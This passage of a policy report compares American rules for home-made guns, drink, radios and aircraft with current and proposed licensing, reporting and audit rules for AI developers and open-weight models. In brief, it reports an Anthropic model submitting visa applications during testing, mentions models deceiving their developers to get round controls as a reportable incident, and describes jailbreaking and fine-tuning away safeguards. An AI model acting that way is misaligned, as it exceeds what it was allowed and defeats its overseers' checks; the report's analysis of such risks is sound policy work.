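| Medicines | Yearly factory registration | Each new drug | Detailed | Based on risk | Allowed, with limits for generics and vaccines | No general exception, but the main rules cover trade |
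| Beer and wine | TTB approval | Most labels for interstate sale, some formulas | Mainly food-safety rules | Based on risk | Allowed, but rarely succeed over drunkenness | 100 or 200 gallons a year of each, no sale |
| Spirits | TTB permit | Most labels for interstate sale, some formulas | Food-safety and plant rules | Officers may enter at any time | Same as beer and wine | Banned, with court challenge pending |
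| Explosives | ATF licence | Classification before shipping | Strict storage rules | At least every three years | Allowed, often without proof of carelessness | No licence for personal, non-business use; storage rules apply |
| Radio equipment | None | Most transmitters | Technical limits | Sample tests of products | Allowed | Five or fewer, no marketing and no kits |

### Ways of limiting home making

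The FAA limits home aircraft building mainly by purpose, because it wants to let people build for learning and enjoyment without giving them a cheap way into the aircraft business. Since the FAA can't observe a builder's motives, it requires him to keep a log and sign a notarised statement. Gun law also depends on purpose, but a home gun maker files nothing, so a prosecutor has to infer his purpose afterwards from what he did.

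Numerical limits are easier to apply. A household with 600 gallons of new wine has exceeded its exemption, whatever its members intended. TTB's rules don't give a reason for the figures, but the exemption is from a tax, and a cap limits how much untaxed drink could reach the market. The FCC's limit of five devices similarly keeps hobbyists from becoming small manufacturers. Nobody counts a family's bottles, so such limits work mostly against people who far exceed them. Gun law sets no such number for makers or dealers.

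A ban on selling home-made goods mostly limits the harm from a maker's mistakes to his own household. It is also easier to enforce than a limit on quantity, because a sale involves a second person who may complain or cooperate with investigators. Federal law bans the sale of home-made beer, wine and radios, but not of home-made planes or guns. The crash record of second-hand amateur-built planes gives some support for a ban, since buyers may not understand a machine they didn't build. With guns, the main worry is that someone who couldn't have passed a background check can buy a gun with no serial number in a private sale.

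The FCC and the FAA are both wary of kits. The FCC exempts home builders from authorisation because they may lack measuring equipment, a reason that doesn't apply to a company selling the same kit to thousands of people. The FAA allows kits as long as the buyer does most of the work. Its test is more precise than ATF's test of how "readily" someone can finish a gun, but it requires a checklist, an inspector and builders who come forward. Aircraft builders have a strong reason to come forward because they can't legally fly without a certificate, whereas someone who makes an unnumbered gun can take it to a shooting range without asking any federal agency.

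The FAA can confine a new home-built plane's test flights to an assigned area because the pilot needs a certificate, the plane needs a registration number, and flying it usually requires an airfield. The limits mainly protect passengers and people on the ground, while the builder accepts most of the remaining risk himself. Testing a home-made gun might protect its owner from a fault, but it would not protect anyone he chose to shoot.

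Congress has used outright bans where it thought officials couldn't enforce a limited permission. It let people brew at home but not distil, because spirits carried a heavy tax and small stills were easy to hide. The machine-gun ban is meant instead to keep the number of these guns in private hands from growing. Under a ban, officials don't have to measure quantities or judge motives, but they still have to find the people who ignore it. Scribner reports that Americans still make moonshine, nearly 160 years after Congress tried to remove every still from people's homes.

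## Current and proposed rules for AI companies, compared with the gun maker's licence

As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or sells an AI model. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and the European Union also requires them to test their models. The federal government reviews new models under arrangements that Congress hasn't written into law. One bill in Congress would require government approval of each advanced model, a power that ATF doesn't have over ordinary rifles.

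### Laws already enacted

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

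A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and guards against them. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. All developers over the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

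The Act doesn't let California stop a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for that office. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

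The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

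The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

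| Law | Heavier duties begin at | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
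| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Yes |

### Federal review without a statute

No statute requires a company to get federal approval before it releases a model. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring such approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because Congress hasn't set the terms, a company that the government turns down has no clear equivalent of the written reasons, hearing and court appeal that the Gun Control Act guarantees a gun maker who is refused a licence.

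In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. It set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their work. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies.

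The task force has also responded to accidents. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with co-sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it went to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the same computing threshold as SB 53 but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

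A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and register with the Commerce Department. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that would judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is closer to how the FDA evaluates a medicine than to anything ATF asks about a gun.

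Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, while developers would only have to register. To get a licence, a verifier would have to be independent of the industry and have adequate methods. It would lose the licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Officials could step in if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-summary site, the Commerce Secretary could then suspend or limit the model.

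The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated, and uses the industry's own specialists. Others object to leaving so much to private bodies and the companies' own plans. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

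Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the July bill, has since revised it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision still relies on independent verifiers, contains no binding federal safety standards and gives the government power to block dangerous models. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published on 2 December by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious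 and immediate danger". This power would apply almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim considers its biggest problem.

Two of the draft's provisions have no parallel in gun law. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, while Congress has shielded gun companies from most lawsuits over criminal misuse.

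Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, is the only one of the three bills that would license AI models. A company would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the evaluations. Under the other two bills, the government would have to act to stop a model.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports that the draft defines a catastrophe by the same figures as SB 53, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.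 Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws.

The blueprint OpenAI published in June would require a federal test before a model's release, but the testers couldn't block the model, and if they missed their deadline the company could release it anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the testing agency's staffing. A gun maker, by contrast, can't start work until he has his licence, even if ATF is late. OpenAI favoured a stricter rule in 2023, when it openly supported licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

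| Proposal | Who would need a licence? | Who could block a model? | On what showing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Outside verifiers; developers register | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI draft | Nobody, but models must meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one in an emergency |
| MONITOR | The developer, for each advanced model | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | None needed before release, since the company must get approval first |
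| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Nobody | – |

None of these proposals is law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it doesn't pass in the weeks left.

### Licensing the company or the model

After ATF vets a gun maker, the maker can release new rifles without showing them to the agency. The MONITOR Act would instead require an AI company to get approval for each advanced model.

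The difference makes some sense, because the two products are dangerous in different ways. Officials already know what a semi-automatic rifle can do, so they mostly worry about who gets it. Nobody, including its developer, knows for certain what a new AI model can do until someone has tested it. A background check on the company's directors wouldn't reveal whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

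AI law has few rules about who can run a company. SB 53 doesn't bar anyone from running an AI company because of a criminal record or past violations. The July FRONTIER bill comes closest to checking who the maker is. A private company would have to tell the government the name of everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and the government would publish a list of registered developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill's text, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. Unlike a gun licence, though, registration wouldn't exclude anyone.

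The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year. That is a small cost for a company spending billions on computing, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply. Manufacturing guns without a licence is a felony.

Gun law covers businesses as small as one-man workshops, while the heavier duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

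### Marking, records and tracing

Each gun leaves the factory with its own serial number. American AI law doesn't require this for copies of a model, and it's hard to see how it could. The copies are identical, so a number would identify the model rather than the copy, much as "P320" identifies a type of pistol. A person who obtained the weights could also change them by fine-tuning.

The closest proposal is Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would create a public registry of models. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* says that companies would also have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 a day. The government would hold a reference copy of each registered model, which might help an investigator identify a stolen one, but the registry wouldn't show who had taken it.

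Some laws require a mark on what a model produces. The EU requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. A 2024 California law goes further, requiring the largest providers to put a hidden mark naming the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Such a mark is rather like the scratches a pistol leaves on a cartridge case, since investigators can learn something from it without having the machine. The mark doesn't name the user, and a cyberattack carried out by an AI system wouldn't carry one.

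The two industries also keep different records. A gun manufacturer records what it made and who received each item, but doesn't have to record whether the design is safe. An AI developer must document its testing and safety plans, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require it to identify its customers or run anything like the background check on a gun buyer. Some developers choose to verify customers before giving them access to sensitive features.

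Police can trace a gun only by asking each business that handled it in turn, because the gun has left the factory's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, may have logs of what each customer asked it to do, and can close an account within minutes. So an AI company may be able to find a criminal customer more easily than a gun factory could, without any tracing system. However, these state laws contain no general rule on what logs a company must keep or for how long, whereas federal rules specify both for a gun dealer's sales forms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no logs of what people do with their copies.

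### Inspections and resident evaluators

The law allows ATF to make one routine inspection of a gun business each year. ATF seldom inspects that often, but it has inspectors and a goal for visiting every gun business. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for regular inspections of AI companies. The EU can evaluate a model, but mainly when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying or when experts warn of a serious risk.

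Some AI companies have nevertheless let in outsiders who stay far longer than an ATF inspector. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

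A resident evaluator can learn things that a yearly visit would not show, such as how staff respond when a test goes badly. Placing evaluators in companies is also practical in this industry, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, while ATF covers tens of thousands of gun businesses. But the evaluators are there because the companies agreed to admit them, and they can't fine anyone or take away a licence. An ATF inspector sees much less but doesn't need the company's permission, and his report can lead to the loss of the business.

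The redactions can remove important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. Gun records raise this problem less often, since a competitor learns little from a list of serial numbers.

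Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argues that legislation is needed to make all companies let them in. Congress would still have to decide who employs the monitors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The July FRONTIER bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer would still choose the auditor. An auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Government Accountability Office would have to report each year on whether the auditors remained independent. The SAFE AI draft would avoid this conflict of interest by using government staff, provided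 the government can recruit enough people able to do the work.

An AI developer's work is also harder to check than a gun maker's. A gun inspector can compare the pistols on the shelf with the entries in a record book and see whether they match. But when an evaluator finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may not have tried the right test.

### Incident reports, thefts and traces

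A gun dealer who discovers that a pistol is missing must report it within 48 hours, even if nobody ever fires it. The closest equivalent for an AI company is the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally define these incidents by actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. A criminal could therefore have a stolen model for months before the company had any duty to tell the state.

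The July FRONTIER bill would close this gap. It counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to tell the police if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers sets deadlines according to the harm, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches such as stolen weights.

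Theft of an AI model is also harder to notice than theft of a gun. A gun shop can discover a missing gun by counting its stock, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers the theft may therefore never start.

A gun trace begins when police find a gun and ask the industry where it came from, whereas an AI incident report begins when the company notices something and decides that it meets the legal definition. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill partly address this reliance on the company by letting members of the public report incidents too. If police found evidence that someone had used AI to plan an attack, they could get a court order for a company's logs, but they would first have to work out which company to ask.

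Incident reports have the advantage that they can warn of a danger before a crime. Under SB 53 and the July bill, a company must report a model that deceives the company to get round its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A gun trace can reveal a trafficking ring, but only after police have recovered at least one of its guns.

### Revoking a licence or blocking a model

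ATF can revoke a gun maker's licence for a wilful violation such as falsifying records, even if nobody was hurt and the guns were no more dangerous than others. The July FRONTIER bill would let officials stop a model because it is dangerous, even if its developer had followed every rule. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises that bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. Gun law has nearly the reverse problem, since ATF can close a shop over paperwork violations but can't stop a licensed factory from selling a lawful design that criminals favour.

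A careless AI company whose models weren't dangerous enough to block would usually face a fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The July bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a company that ignored a duty for a month could owe $30 million. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have banned developers that didn't take part in federal testing from releasing advanced models, including as open source. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day.

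An order to stop can sometimes take effect more quickly and completely against an AI company than against a gun maker. When ATF revokes a gun maker's licence, the guns already sold stay with their owners. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer on the same day, so an order to suspend the model could work even after release. The order would do little about weights already published or stolen, which is a reason to test those models before release.

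## Where the rules could place home and open-source AI builders

A hobbyist can train a small AI model on a home computer without telling any official in California, New York or the European Union. Like the home gunsmith, he is free to do this mostly because legislators set the threshold for legal duties above him. A gun maker's duties depend on why he makes guns, but an AI developer's depend mainly on how much computing power he uses and, in America, on his company's revenue.

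### How present rules spare small and open builders

Nobody could reach the computing thresholds at home. The European Commission (2025) offers a way to estimate a model's training computation by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. A good gaming graphics card performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, it would need about 32 years to reach 10²³ operations and about 32,000 years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

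According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, or weights. A smaller model can still count if it handles a wide range of tasks. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

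A developer whose model does count is partly exempt if he gives it away. He doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or supply it to businesses that build on the model, and if he is outside the EU he doesn't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, he must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it without charge, and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use them. He still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

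An open-source developer loses the exception if his model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. He then has the same duties as a company that keeps its weights secret. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that his model is less capable than expected for that amount of training.

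The EU has a separate test for people who modify somebody else's model. A fine-tuner takes on the duties of a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Even then, the fine-tuner has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission set the threshold high so that most people can build on existing models without any paperwork.

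American rules also depend on a developer's revenue, although in California revenue determines only which developers have the heavier duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, before their FRONTIER bill, would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

Revenue shows fairly well whether a developer can afford lawyers and auditors, but it's a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up could spend $2 billion of its investors' money on training, give the weights away and earn almost nothing. The June draft wouldn't have covered it, and the July bill wouldn't have counted it as a large developer, because that label requires revenue as well as spending.

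Neither California nor New York makes a general exception for open models, though California's duty to secure a model against theft covers only unreleased weights. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft lists no exception for open models either.

Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would have covered only the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones, subject to a challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear how they would treat open weights. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Meanwhile, other members of Congress were pursuing legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of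 Chinese ones, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes.

The White House has gone furthest in exempting open models. Its framework for reviewing new models, finished in early August 2026, asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, names Nvidia among the companies whose open models are exempt. The review is voluntary, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

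This exemption differs from the home gun maker's. It covers Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, because of how Nvidia distributes its models. It also exempts the releases for which testing beforehand matters most, since nobody can recall published weights. The best argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so the government will often have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model some months before it appears in an open one.

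The Commerce Department had reasoned along similar lines in a January 2025 export rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download something stronger. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

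### Four builders and five lines

Four hypothetical builders show how much depends on where legislators draw the line. Ana trains a small model from scratch on her own graphics card, for fun. Ben downloads a strong open-weight model and fine-tunes it over a weekend on eight rented data-centre chips. The third builder is the start-up that made the model Ben downloaded. It used 2 × 10²⁵ operations for training, released the weights for free and earns $5 million a year running the model for customers. The fourth is a frontier developer that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations, keeps its weights private and has revenue in the billions.

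If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Ben's weekend takes roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.007 per cent of what the start-up used. At $3 an hour for each chip, he would pay about $1,150. He would need about 4,800 such weekends to become a provider under the EU's one-third test.

The table tests each builder against the American rules for home-made guns, beer, radios and aircraft, and then against the computing thresholds. "Spared" means the builder escapes the duties that a company would have.

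| Line | Ana, small model | Ben, fine-tuned model | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business purpose (guns) | Spared | Spared | Covered | Covered |
| Limited quantity and no sale (beer) | Spared | Spared until he posts it online | Covered | Covered |
| Personal use and no kits (radio) | Spared | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Maker does the major part (aircraft) | Spared, after an inspection | Covered | Covered | Covered |
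| Computing threshold | Spared | Spared | Covered in the EU only | Covered |

Every line spares Ana and covers the frontier developer. They disagree about Ben and, less often, about the start-up.

Under the line drawn in gun law, Ben is exempt because he isn't trying to earn a living, and he would stay exempt however dangerous his model became. The start-up could try the same defence because it gives the weights away and charges only for hosting. ATF rejected a similar argument for workshops that charged customers for time on a milling machine, because it considered returning the finished receiver to be distribution. A regulator who followed ATF would probably find the start-up to be in business.

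The beer line works for Ben only while he keeps the model to himself. If he posts it on a sharing site for free, he has made only one model and sold nothing, but thousands of people may soon have it. A yearly limit of 200 gallons restrains a home brewer who gives beer away because he has to make each bottle, but a similar limit wouldn't restrain Ben because other people make the copies. A legislator who worried about this would need a rule about publishing, like New Jersey's rule on gun files, which applies to gifts as well as sales.

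The radio line excludes Ben because he started from something a company had already built. The FCC exempts home builders because they may have no means of testing their sets. That reason would apply to Ana, but it applies less well to Ben, because the start-up could have tested the model before he downloaded it. The aircraft line excludes him because he did 0.007 per cent of the work, if computation is a fair measure of work. Ana would pass that test, though she would then face the equivalent of the FAA's inspection.

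The computing line spares Ben for nearly the same reason that the aircraft line excludes him, which is that his own contribution is small. The FAA treats a small contribution as a sign that the builder is really buying a product, and it wants somebody to certify that product, whereas the EU treats it as a reason to leave the fine-tuner alone. California's definition is also based on the computing power that a developer has used himself or intends to use, so the start-up's total doesn't count towards Ben's. These positions are consistent if someone else has already taken responsibility for the downloaded model. The start-up has to do so in the EU, since 2 × 10²⁵ operations puts it above the line for systemic risk, but nobody has to in the United States.

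### Fine-tuning and gun kits

Ben's weekend is much like finishing a pistol kit, because in both cases a company has done nearly all the skilled and expensive work and the customer does the rest with cheap tools and easily found instructions. In its 2022 rule, ATF looked at how readily a buyer could turn a set of parts into a working gun. An official who applied the same test to a dangerous model would look at how much time, skill and money Ben needed. The share of the work he did would matter only as evidence of that.

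The one-third test depends on how much computing power a modification uses, not on how readily someone can make it. Lawyers writing on the blog Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models can do by fine-tuning them, even on fairly small datasets. They also note that the Commission expects few modifications to reach one-third. A fine-tuner might therefore make a model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties, while another might become a provider by using an enormous amount of computing power to improve a model's Danish.

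The comparison with kits is weaker in one way, because a pistol kit must be assembled before it is a gun, while a downloaded model is ready to run. If Ben fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing harmful requests, he is removing a restriction from a finished product. That is more like converting a rifle into a machine gun than building a rifle, and federal law forbids such conversions at home. An equivalent rule for AI would make it an offence to remove the safeguards from a model above some level of ability. It would be hard to enforce, and it would need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to test them.

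The kit rule also put the duties on the seller. A similar rule for AI would leave Ben alone and give the duties to the start-up. The start-up couldn't usefully number its copies or check everyone who downloaded them, but it could test the weights before release, including for what a determined fine-tuner might do with them.

In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its own danger threshold. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would struggle to do the same testing, which is a reason for governments to offer it themselves if they ever require it.

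Ben may not need to rent chips, because some companies will fine-tune a model on their own servers using examples that a customer uploads. ATF's 2015 ruling on workshops depended on who controlled the tools, which suggests treating these companies like the workshops. They control the tools, and they can look at the uploaded examples and refuse the job. The case is weaker for a firm that only rents out chips, since it may not know what the customer is doing with them.

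### How far open models trail, and how long their safeguards last

What Ben does matters more because the models he can download are months behind the best, rather than years. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many kinds of test. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has widened, and Hedlin thinks it is narrowing.

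A home user may have to wait longer, because the strongest open models need specialised hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of about a year earlier. On that estimate, an expensive home computer can do what only a few companies could do about a year before.

Even a lag of a few months can give software companies time to find and fix their own weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get an open model of similar skill. The June draft would have helped by requiring large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. A few months would help less against a biological danger, because vaccines and laboratory rules take longer to change than software does. And when models improve quickly, a five-month gap is a larger difference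 in ability than it used to be.

Safeguards on open models are generally weak. Hedlin says that users can often remove them easily because they can alter the weights directly. Users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards with a clever prompt (jailbreaking), but the company can then fix the weakness or close the user's account, while a publisher of open weights can do neither. Models also differ in how well they resist such prompts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites government tests in which Chinese open models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones.

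Researchers have had some success with a different approach, keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on biological threats out of the training data for several small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. But a model could still use the information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The method also suits biological threats better than cyberattacks, because developers can leave out specialist biology without much loss, while a model that writes good software will probably have learned much of what it needs to attack software.

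### The argument from gun rights

Some gun-rights writers think it is a mistake to look for a line at all. After the public had been unable to use Anthropic's Fable model for 20 days, the newsletter Open Source Defense accused Anthropic and OpenAI of giving up their freedom by letting the government into their decisions, and said they should have gone to court. Its main evidence is the internet. The writer thinks that requiring licenses for innovation on the web in 1995 would have left the world poorer, and estimates that consumers have gained tens of trillions of dollars or more from the lack of such a system.

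The internet is a fair example of the benefits that early regulation might have prevented. It is weaker evidence about a technology with different dangers, because nobody feared that a website could help a small group make a biological weapon.

The newsletter's deeper claim is that spreading dangerous technology widely also spreads the means to defend against it. How well that works depends on the danger. Someone with a gun at home may deter a burglar, and a small company can use a good open model to look for security holes in its own software. But owning a model protects people much less against an epidemic that someone else started with help from the same model.

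In *The Authoritarian Mind*, published in Shooting News Weekly, a gun writer reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. She was responding to ControlAI, which campaigns to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI. She accepts that regulation might work for a short time, since a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a big illegal gun factory. But she thinks printed guns show that controlling the big manufacturers can't contain a technology for ever, and that one day people will be able to do advanced AI research in their basements. A supporter of licensing could agree with all of this and still want that short period of control. The disagreement is over how long it would last and how people would use that time.

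### Is a licence workable?

In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known practical case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that governments could catch them only by watching data centres ever more closely as training grew cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard, they noted, had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips in two months.

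Even if Falcon's chips had run at full speed throughout its training, they would have performed about 6 × 10²³ operations, some 160 times fewer than the American threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell 44-fold again over seven years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 2 × 10²⁴ then, below both the EU and American thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers the newest and most expensive models but, a few years later, misses cheaper ones that are just as capable. Legislators can lower the threshold, but each time they do, it covers more small builders.

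Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a licence would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications depended on one company's model, a single flaw could expose them all, and a person the model unfairly rejected for one job might be rejected for every job. Licensed companies would also gain influence over the regulator.

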